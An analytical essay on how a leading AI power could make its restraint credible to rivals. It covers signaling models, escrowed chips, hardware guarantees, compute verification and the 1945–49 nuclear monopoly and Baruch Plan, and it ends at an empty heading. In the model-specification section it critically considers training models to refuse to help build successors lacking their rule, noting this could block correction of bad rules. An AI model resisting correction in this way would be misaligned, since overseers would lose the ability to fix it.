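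The charge continued after the summit, which suggests it was more than a tactic for that meeting. On 10 October, about two weeks later, China News Service's *美国AI霸权与数字殖民的实质与对全球危害* (2026) accused the United States of praising open innovation while practising a technological blockade, and Qing's article appeared in November. But the export controls were still in force, so China still had something to bargain for.

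A tactical complaint should also soften when the other side makes concessions, and there is a little evidence on whether this happens. The US government has considered allowing some chip sales to China case by case. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai saw this as a compromise by a government that wanted to keep its Chinese customers without letting China have a steady supply of computing power, rather than as a change of heart. They may have read the policy correctly. If Chinese officials read it the same way, partial concessions on chips will do little to make American assurances more believable.

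## How a leading state could make its restraint believable

A concession on chips would reassure China only if an aggressive American government would have refused to make it. The same is true of a promise of restraint, which here means not threatening other states' survival even when able to. But a government that planned to dominate its rivals would also promise restraint, to keep them quiet until it was strong enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest look for ways to make the promise believable.

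Some Americans might see any such promise as a needless concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that its purpose is to spare the United States a war, and that the country would give up only the ability to threaten its rivals' survival. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States built its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

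### How much reassurance a rival needs

In Patell and Guest's game, state A signals its intentions and state B then attacks or waits. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. Only an aggressive A would gain from exploiting its advantage.

As before, B waits only while its expected loss from waiting is no greater than its loss from war. Suppose each side would lose 10 from war and B would lose 200 from domination. B's expected loss from waiting is then 200 times the chance of domination, so it waits only if it puts that chance at 5% or less.

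This standard is hard to meet, since few governments could be 95% sure how another country's future leaders will behave. But it assumes that A is certain to gain the advantage. If B thinks A has only a 20% chance of gaining it, B's expected loss from waiting is 40 times the chance that A is aggressive, and B will wait as long as that chance is no higher than 25%. If A has only a 5% chance of gaining the advantage, B will wait even if it is sure that A is aggressive.

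Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much easier to demonstrate while rivals still doubt that anyone will gain a decisive advantage. A rival that put the chance of American aggression at 30% would need only a little reassurance to lower it to 25%. But the standard gets stricter as AI improves. If B concludes from new test results that the advantage has a 60% chance of arriving, it will tolerate only about an 8% chance of aggression. A signal that reassured B one year could be too weak the next, even though A's intentions had not changed.

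### Four ways to back a promise with a cost

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can back up their words. They can tie their hands, so that they will suffer politically if they later fail to follow through, or sink costs by spending money at the start, for instance on mobilising troops.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that these costs differ in when they fall and whether they depend on what the state does later. Combining the two distinctions in other ways gives two more kinds of cost. A state pays instalment costs in the future whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory. It pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them by doing what it said it would. Quek's examples include bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but make a later war less costly.

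Fearon and Quek were mainly interested in threats. Patell and Guest apply the four kinds of cost to a promise of restraint. Suppose domination would be worth 150 to an aggressive state, and the state backs its promise with a cost of 160. Once it has its advantage, it faces these results:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Result if it dominates | Result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | −10 | 0 |
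| Sunk | At the start | −10 | −160 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | −10 | −160 |
| Reducible | At the start, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | −10 | 0 |

With tied hands or a reducible cost, the state does better to hold back, because dominating would leave it 10 worse off. With a sunk or instalment cost, it loses the 160 whether or not it dominates, so it may as well dominate.

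Tied hands work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is greater than the gain from domination. If the penalty were 100, domination would still bring a net gain of 50, so an aggressive state would make the promise, wait for its advantage and then break its word. If the penalty is large enough, both kinds of state will make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on it even though it never finds out which kind it was dealing with.

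Patell and Guest describe an unusual case in which the penalty would also reveal whether A is aggressive. An aggressive government might be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once than accept the penalty. Its refusal to make the promise would then reveal that it was aggressive, but its rival would respond by attacking.

A large enough penalty is hard to find. The usual candidate is audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer when they break a public promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries could do little to punish a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of simply outgrowing its rivals, but they doubt this loss would be enough to deter it.

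Sunk costs would not make a promise of restraint believable, because an aggressive state would pay them too. Spending money can help to show that a threat is serious, because a determined state usually cares more about the dispute than a bluffer does. With a promise of restraint, the dishonest state gains more from being believed. Suppose again that each side would lose 10 in a war. A restrained state will pay up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one will pay up to 160, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 150 later. Any sum large enough to deter an aggressive state would therefore deter a restrained one too. If the United States spent billions of dollars on a gesture of goodwill, China would learn only that Washington wanted to avoid an attack, as either kind of government would.

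Instalment costs have the same weakness, and a state might also stop paying them. For example, if the United States promised to fund hospitals abroad for thirty years, a dominant United States could break that promise too.

Reducible costs are more promising because they work like a deposit. The state gives up something valuable at the start and recovers it by showing restraint, so nobody has to be willing to punish it later. The deposit still has to be worth more to the state than domination. Powerful AI could make this harder, because the country might become so rich that today's enormous sums would seem trivial.

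### A later government may want something else

In these calculations, A's type never changes. Governments change with elections, though, and leaders may become more ambitious as their power grows. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Even if B is sure that A is restrained now, A might turn aggressive by the time it gains its advantage, and the same limit applies to the chance of that change. With the earlier figures of 10 and 200, B waits only if it puts that chance at 5% or less.

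This limit applies only if the penalty is too small to deter a newly aggressive government from dominating its rivals. If the penalty is 160 and the new government would gain 150 from domination, it will hold back, as its predecessor would have. If it would gain 200, it will break the promise. The United States would therefore have to set the penalty high enough to restrain the most ambitious government it might plausibly elect.

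The limit is also harder to meet over a long period. If each year brings a 1% chance that an aggressive government takes power, the total chance passes 5% in the sixth year. A rival that expected to catch up within five years could accept the risk of waiting, but one that expected to stay behind for good could not.

Libya shows how a change of government can undo an assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro write in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that Muammar Gaddafi asked several times for American promises not to try to overthrow him, and got them, before he gave up his early nuclear programme under a 2003 agreement. In 2011, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against him, even though the original assurance may have been sincere.

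Regular diplomacy can ease the problem a little, because each meeting gives the rival new evidence about the current government. Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. But how these officials acted in ordinary times may not show how they would act with overwhelming power, and the next president could replace them.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also use new AI capabilities with restraint. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. But he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, which would give the United States repeated chances to earn a reputation for restraint. Since a patient aggressor could also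 behave well for years, China would learn most from this record if the United States had already passed up real opportunities to exploit its power.

### Experiments on threats and assurances

Quek tested some of these ideas in a survey of 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a dispute in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z leaves a piece of territory. Each participant read about one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. A high sunk cost raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27, and a high tied-hands cost raised it from 4.45 to 4.91. Low costs of these two kinds made no reliable difference, and the evidence for instalment costs was weak. Reducible costs had the clearest effect, raising the average from 3.11 with no cost to 4.04 with a low cost and 4.95 with a high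 one.

A threat that costs nothing should be equally believable in all four versions, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the questions seems to have changed opinions by more than most of the costs did. Sunk costs also worked well at making threats believable in this experiment, although in theory they do nothing to show restraint, so results about threats are a poor guide to assurances. The same caution applies to *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, in which Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that members of the Israeli parliament responded to both tied hands and sunk costs, because those politicians were judging a leader's resolve.

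Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a stronger state can more easily make further demands later. According to a historical study they cite, Mao Zedong became convinced that the United States was aggressive when American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea in October 1950, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint. Pauly (2025) similarly argues in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states' threats succeed only about a third of the time because the states they threaten often expect punishment even if they comply.

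In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to imagine themselves as policy advisers in a crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkaku Islands. China threatened to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. Some participants read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. The researchers also varied whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

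Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely China was to put pressure on American forces even after it got the islands. China's superiority made its assurance about 0.18 points less believable and its threat about 0.40 points more believable. A record of keeping the agreement with Vietnam made the assurance 0.34 points more believable and did not weaken the threat. It also made participants about 13% less willing to resist China's demand. However, China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in how much participants believed the assurance.

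Patell and Guest also cite a 2025 experiment by Takei, which tested whether breaking a commitment to peace damages a country's reputation. Takei asked 1,515 American adults about a future military build-up by China or Japan and told some of them that it broke an earlier commitment to peace. On a four-point scale, this information lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points and in Japan's by 0.16. The build-up was the same either way, so the drop came from the broken commitment. But learning of the broken commitment did not make people significantly less willing to work with either government, which suggests the practical penalty might be mild.

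No participant in these surveys was judging a state with overwhelming power. The stronger China in the 2018 survey had only regional superiority, and it would still have needed other countries to believe it in later disputes. Cebul and colleagues give this need as one reason a good reputation can restrain a state, but a decisive advantage might remove the need. The participants were also members of the American public judging China or Japan, whereas the United States would have to convince leaders in Beijing. Still, the surveys make it plausible that the United States could somewhat lower China's estimate of the danger by keeping its agreements now. That could be enough for a rival that saw slightly more danger than it would accept, but not for one that was nearly certain of American aggression.

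### Arrangements that limit what a state can do

Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it impossible, or at least very hard, for the leading state to abuse its advantage later. Such a guarantee would restrain a later government whatever it wanted. Some of their other proposals would leave abuse possible but increase the penalty for it.

**Rules in model specifications.** AI companies publish specifications for how their models should behave. An American company could include a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter, and train its models to refuse any request that would break it. If the models always refused such requests, the government could not use them to threaten another country's survival.

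A rival could read the specification but could not tell from it how the model behaved or whether the Pentagon had a different version. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. Even a model with perfect refusals might help with ordinary scientific research that the armed forces later turned into a weapon, which they could use without the model. It might also help build a successor that had no such rule.

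Patell and Guest consider training each model to refuse to help build a successor unless the successor had the same rule. People might then be unable to correct a model whose rules turned out to be bad, and the same technique could lock in principles much worse than respect for sovereignty. For now, a specification is more useful as a public promise that would be embarrassing to withdraw than as a guarantee.

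**War-powers law.** A law requiring Congress to approve any first strike would take away the president's authority to order one alone. Patell and Guest use "first strike" for any attack, nuclear or not, meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The Constitution already requires Congress to approve a formal war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking first. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report such an attack within 48 hours and end the fighting within 60 days unless Congress approves it. Government lawyers argued that the 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as the kind of "hostilities" that trigger the 60-day limit.

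Foreign governments could easily observe this measure by reading the law and following the debates about it. The law would need careful wording to cover an AI-enabled first strike, which might be over in an afternoon and involve no soldiers. A 2014 bill that never became law covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice of it to eight members of Congress. A rival would also have to believe that Congress would refuse to approve a strike, but a Congress that expected an easy victory might approve it or repeal the law.

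Some reforms could even alarm the rival. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules on autonomous weapons, or on the secret programmes likely to contain AI-designed weapons, China might conclude that the United States had built something new. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes more generally that costly signals can confuse some of their audiences.

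In an escrow arrangement, the United States would give a third party something valuable to hold and would lose it if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips. American companies could keep a large number of them in a country that Washington had little control over and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States attacked a rival's sovereignty, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Because the companies could use the chips where they were, the deposit could stay abroad indefinitely, so the United States could not wait to get it back and then attack.

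The host could easily count the chips it held, but the rival would also need to know how many remained in the United States. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If so, it would have to keep eight-ninths of its computing power abroad for the host to be able to reduce it to equality with China. The threat of losing a much smaller deposit might not deter a government that expected to dominate its rivals.

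The companies would also have to trust the host not to steal the models running on the chips. A state strong enough to dominate China might be able to retake the chips by force, although it would have to attack China and the host at the same time to stop the host from destroying the chips. The terms would also need to cover a war that the rival started, because Washington would be unlikely to accept the rule in Patell and Guest's model, where A loses its deposit in any war.

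A temporary deposit could still be useful. If the United States got its chips back only some years after reaching an agreed level of AI, its rivals would have those years to negotiate or catch up.

A leading state could make its restraint more believable by building weapons that can only defend. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Some might fire only after detecting an attack, and others might stop working outside a set area. States already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, which suggests that such limits are feasible. But those locks restrain individuals, not the state that owns the weapons.

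A weapon can detect its own location more easily than it can detect who started a war. If its lock depended on detecting an attack, the owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Location is harder to fake, but a limit based on it can also prevent retaliation. Patell and Guest mention an American Minuteman missile that would disable itself on entering an adversary's airspace. That missile could not start a nuclear war against China, but it would also no longer deter an attack, because it could not be used to retaliate.

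Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody could remove the limits and that the United States was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Even a purely defensive weapon can help an aggressor. A missile shield, for example, would stop a rival's retaliation, so a country worried about its second-strike capability would want limits on American defences as well.

**Automatic penalties.** The United States could also install a mechanism that would weaken it if it launched a first strike. Patell and Guest's example is a switch that would cut off electricity to crucial military data centres. The United States could still attack, but it would gain less by doing so. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a similar mechanism. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended.

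Inspectors could examine the switch, but both governments would also have to trust the sensors that triggered it. An enemy might forge evidence of an American attack, or the system might make a mistake. If it had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be about 18%. A manual override would prevent such an accident, but a government that had launched a first strike would use it too. The switch would also not affect a new data centre built without one.

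**Limits in the hardware.** Some researchers want to build devices called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees into AI hardware, to enforce agreed rules about what the chips could do. In principle, the devices could prevent the United States from developing AI with especially threatening capabilities, so a later government would not have such AI to misuse. Their designers said in a 2025 paper that the technology might still need several years of development.

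The rival would have to check that the devices worked and that the United States had no large stock of chips without them. The rules would also be hard to write. A system that is good at science in general may also be good at designing weapons, so a limit strict enough to prevent weapons design could block valuable research.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic penalties today, and they are not sure it should. If such mechanisms existed, a rival might also use them to demand commitments far beyond respect for its sovereignty.

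### Checking for hidden systems

Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Combining measures helps more if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States will try to dominate it, and that each of three measures has a 50% chance of stopping the attempt. If the measures fail independently, the chance of domination is a little under 4%, below the 5% limit in the earlier example. If they can only fail together, because the United States might have a secret AI system that none of them covers, the chance is 15%. Getting better at finding hidden systems may therefore be more useful than adding a fourth restriction.

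The rival would need to confirm that the AI systems it knew about were safe and that there were no others. Arms inspectors have solved problems that look similar. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that inspectors could tell them apart by physical measurements, because the missiles carried different warheads. No comparable measurement can show what harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to understand how neural networks work internally, but have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

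It is easier to check what a known data centre is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a centre's AI computers and the outside world, which inspectors could use as raw evidence when checking the owner's account of its work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current that chips draw, which can differ between training a model and answering customers' questions. Inspectors might therefore catch a company that was secretly training a model while claiming only to serve customers. But the measurements came only from Nvidia's H200 chip, and inspectors would need the method to work across large data centres with many kinds of hardware.

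These techniques cannot reveal a data centre that inspectors do not know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* explicitly leaves that problem aside. Satellites can find large sites but provide imprecise information about them. Cottier and Bye could give only a wide range for the computing power at Horinger, even though they already knew the campus's location.

Inspectors can also visit in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which nobody can yet carry out, would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception. Visits would also give away information, so the United States would have to show inspectors enough to convince them without helping China to copy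 its models or plan an attack on its data centres.

Counting chips would miss progress that comes from better methods, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) asks how governments could check limits on research. Some research could also weaken inspections. If developers learned to train a powerful model across many small, scattered sites, inspectors could no longer concentrate on a few large ones. There are many proposals for dealing with such problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight detailed plans for international AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred policies.

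Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for someone to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development by two countries, one of them six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need twelve months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need less than six, because both countries would have kept adding computing power. In Gan's example, inspections can sustain the pause for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

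Gan's figures are illustrative and describe a pause by both countries, not restraint by one. But growing computing power would create the same difficulty for China if it relied on American restraint. The faster the United States could turn a hidden project into a decisive advantage, the earlier China would have to discover it. An inspection system that gave China enough warning in 2026 might not do so a few years later, even if the United States had kept every promise.

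## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 it offered to place atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs, provided the Soviet Union first opened itself to inspection. The two countries never agreed, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

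### Keeping the secret from an ally

The United States and Britain built the bomb while fighting Germany alongside the Soviet Union, but they chose not to tell the Soviets about it. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, each promised to reveal nothing about the project to a third country without the other's consent. The Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control* describes Winston Churchill's hope that an Anglo-American monopoly would win the war and then secure the peace. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* records that in September 1944 the two leaders rejected a suggestion that they tell the world about the project and seek an agreement on controlling it. They also called for inquiries into the physicist Niels Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

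Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Manhattan Project. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to inform the Soviet Union and start talks before the bomb was ready. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of his memorandum to the American government, which warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He thought talks among wartime allies could create the trust that any system of control would need. His meeting with Roosevelt mostly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), although Bohr left believing that he had made an impression.

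Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, also feared an arms race. They thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and they wanted countries to exchange scientific information freely and admit international inspectors to every atomic laboratory and plant. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet effort to take twenty years, and a government that believed him had little reason to hurry into talks.

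Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his mind more than once. In April 1945 he told the new president, Harry Truman, that the United States could not expect to remain the only country with the bomb (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). By July he doubted that the United States could safely share the discovery with a police state, and he suggested first using the American head start to make the Soviet Union freer.

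### What Truman told Stalin

On 24 July 1945, eight days after the first atomic test, Truman walked over to Stalin at the Potsdam conference and told him that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say it was atomic or propose talks about it. No official record of the conversation is known, but witnesses cited in the State Department's *Editor's Note* recalled that Stalin showed little curiosity. Truman concluded that Stalin had not understood.

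Stalin had known about the project three years before Truman did, according to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*. Two weeks before the conversation, Soviet intelligence had summarised what its agents knew in the NKGB's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945). They knew roughly when the test would take place, how the bomb worked and how much uranium and plutonium the Americans had. Their main error was to expect an explosion at most about a third as powerful as the real one.

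Truman's vagueness therefore concealed almost nothing from Stalin, and it made a bad impression. Gordin (2009), in *What Happened at Potsdam*, quotes the Soviet marshal Georgii Zhukov, who saw the remark as attempted blackmail and recalled Stalin saying that evening that they must speed up their own work. Gordin also cites the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who thinks the most important thing Stalin learned was that Truman was withholding information. When a rival has good spies, it mainly learns from a partial disclosure how frank the leading state is willing to be.

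The remark probably did little by itself to speed up the Soviet programme. The United States destroyed Hiroshima thirteen days later, and Stalin ordered a crash programme the same month. Truman's secretary of state, James Byrnes, later explained the vagueness by saying he had feared that a fuller account would bring the Soviet Union into the war against Japan sooner, a concern that had little to do with the postwar balance.

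### A threat or a partnership

By September, Stimson had reversed his July position. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he argued that if the United States negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviet Union would become more suspicious and work harder to build its own. He thought it mattered less whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty than whether it was a willing partner by then.

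Stimson proposed that the United States stop making atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed not to make any. The United States would also lock away its existing bombs if all three countries promised not to use them unless they all consented. He wanted Washington to make this offer directly to Moscow, because he thought the Soviets would not take a conference of many small countries seriously. He admitted that the approach might help the Soviets get the bomb a little sooner. He did not explain how the United States would check that the Soviets had stopped work.

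Byrnes preferred to use the bomb as an unspoken threat, but this failed when he tried it at a conference of foreign ministers in London that month. At one tense moment, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, according to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*. Byrnes went home disillusioned with the bomb as a tool of diplomacy.

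Stimson's plan also failed, because of opposition at home. Truman's cabinet discussed it on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, and talked mostly about whether to give away secrets. Stimson's successor, Robert Patterson, supported him in a *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, but the navy secretary, James Forrestal, considered the bomb the property of the American people. In polls that month, about 70% of public respondents and more than 90% of congressional respondents opposed sharing atomic secrets. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that the Soviets lacked. Scientists tried to explain that the basic physics was already public and the main obstacles to building a bomb were industrial, but few people listened.

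In November Truman adopted Bush's three-stage plan, which would work through the United Nations. Countries would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists, then share practical knowledge and set up inspections, and finally all agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves replied the next day that it should keep producing material for them until the talks had made progress. The Soviet Union later objected to this part of the American approach.

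### The American and Soviet plans

The most detailed American proposal was the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who led its expert advisers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, shaped most of its ideas. The group did not think inspectors could adequately police atomic plants owned by individual countries, because the same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb.

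The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own every uranium mine and every plant that could help to make a weapon. This would simplify inspection, because any mine run by a government would be a violation, whatever the government said it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no one country could seize them all if the system collapsed.

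The group left out punishments because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Under their plan, the United States would share information and hand over its plants in stages, and hand over its bombs last. They did not say when it would stop making new bombs. They also relied partly on "denatured" uranium, which they believed nobody could use in a weapon, but denaturing it in this way later proved technically impossible.

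Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he revised it. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats this as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe also stress two other changes: Baruch left much of the mining and refining to private companies, and he insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

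Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan that reversed the order:

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union | Ban on making, keeping or using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in the last stage | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
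| Checks | Begin before the United States disarms | Follow the ban |
| Violations | International punishment without a veto | Punishment under each country's own laws; the Security Council veto remains |

Gromyko also proposed a committee for exchanging scientific information. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations, lists industrial production methods among the subjects it would cover. The Soviet Union would have gained a good deal, because it was still struggling to build its first experimental reactor.

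### Why each order left one side exposed

Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and atomic plants while the United States kept its bombs and could still make more. If the talks had then collapsed, American bomber crews would have known which sites to target. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could have left after the survey of Soviet sites, having given up very little.

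Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. Washington, he argued, wanted to see both cards before it decided whether to continue the game. The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the United States should be able to go on making bombs through most of the process.

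Gromyko's sequence shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home and was relying on the bomb to deter an invasion of western Europe, while the Soviet Union kept about 175 divisions after demobilising. *Soviet's Proposal*, a report of the debate, records that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered Gromyko by recalling agreements that states had broken. Acheson's committee had already written, in its covering letter to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, that a mere promise to outlaw the weapon offered little hope of security.

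The two sides also differed in what they could take back. If the agreement failed, the United States would still have known how to rebuild its bombs, though perhaps it could not have done so before a Soviet army had crossed Germany. The Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its mines secret again once American officers knew them. Smaller steps would have reduced the danger for both countries, but each would still have had to judge whether a few bombs were a fair exchange for the location of a mine.

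Inspection was an even harder problem. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have shown the Americans enough to reassure them without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Stalin wanted no foreign inspectors in the country. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said that inspection mattered much less than the Americans thought and that only cooperation among countries could guarantee control.

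Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the Security Council veto over punishing treaty violations, though several Americans thought the veto was irrelevant. Wallace argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they wished, even by going to war. A Soviet veto could not have stopped them. But Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

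### From Bikini to the Soviet test

In July 1946, while the two plans were under discussion, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on a fleet of target ships. It invited foreign observers, including Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe connect the tests with rivalry between the American armed services over money and a role in atomic war. Soviet officials had no particular reason to see the tests that way. They watched the United States learn how to use the bomb at sea while it was telling them in New York that it was willing to give the bomb up.

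By the autumn the Soviet Union had privately made its refusal clear. The diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policy without outside interference or control. The aide concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection.

The Soviet public position did change a little. Holloway (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, describes cables in which Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. Molotov suggested adding inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had its veto, and Stalin agreed in November. The claim in the Department of Energy's history that neither side showed any inclination to alter its position is therefore slightly too strong. But Holloway does not take the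 cables as proof that Stalin wanted an agreement, since Stalin also had good reason to make the Soviet alternative look sensible.

At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The United States had won the vote but not secured the plan's adoption, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. Discussion continued into 1948 without result. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, years before most American planners had expected it.

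### Why the United States gained so little from its monopoly

Some Americans wanted to use the bomb while only the United States had it. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting atomic weapons. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The political writer James Burnham recommended subversion first and air strikes if that failed.

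The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, well known as a pacifist, also wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for lasting peace. Someone who heard him speak remembered him going further and arguing that the two powers would eventually fight a far worse war unless the United States launched a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Historians still disagree about whether Russell supported starting a war or only threatening one to win an agreement.

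The logic of preventive war supported those who favoured a strike on the Soviet Union, but Truman did not order one. In 1945 power had already shifted towards the United States, and the next shift would favour the Soviet Union. The leading state therefore had the stronger reason to attack, whereas in most discussions of AI the rival fears waiting.

One reason the United States did not strike the Soviet Union was that an attack would probably have failed. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic plants were scattered, and American planners did not know where many of them were. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that such a war would have killed millions of Soviets, hundreds of thousands or more people in allied countries, and tens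 of thousands of Americans in combat.

Americans were also tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. Some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate the country's principles, and many believed alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without one. It is hard to tell how much the moral objection mattered, because a strike was unattractive on military grounds anyway. Talk of preventive war became more common in 1950, after the Soviet test.

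American ignorance of Soviet progress may have helped to keep the peace. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and some officials were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe think that good intelligence about Soviet progress might have strengthened the case for a strike. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state may attack because it cannot see what its rival is building. American leaders could not see this either, but they assumed that the Soviet Union had made little progress.

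The same weaknesses explain why the United States could not extract large concessions. If it could not win a war quickly with its bombs, a threat to use them in a dispute over who governed Poland or Romania was hardly believable, and Stalin knew enough not to give in. In June 1948, while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs, he cut the land routes to West Berlin. The Americans and British supplied the city by air instead of threatening to bomb Moscow. The monopoly may still have made Stalin more cautious about war.

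### Why the Soviet Union waited

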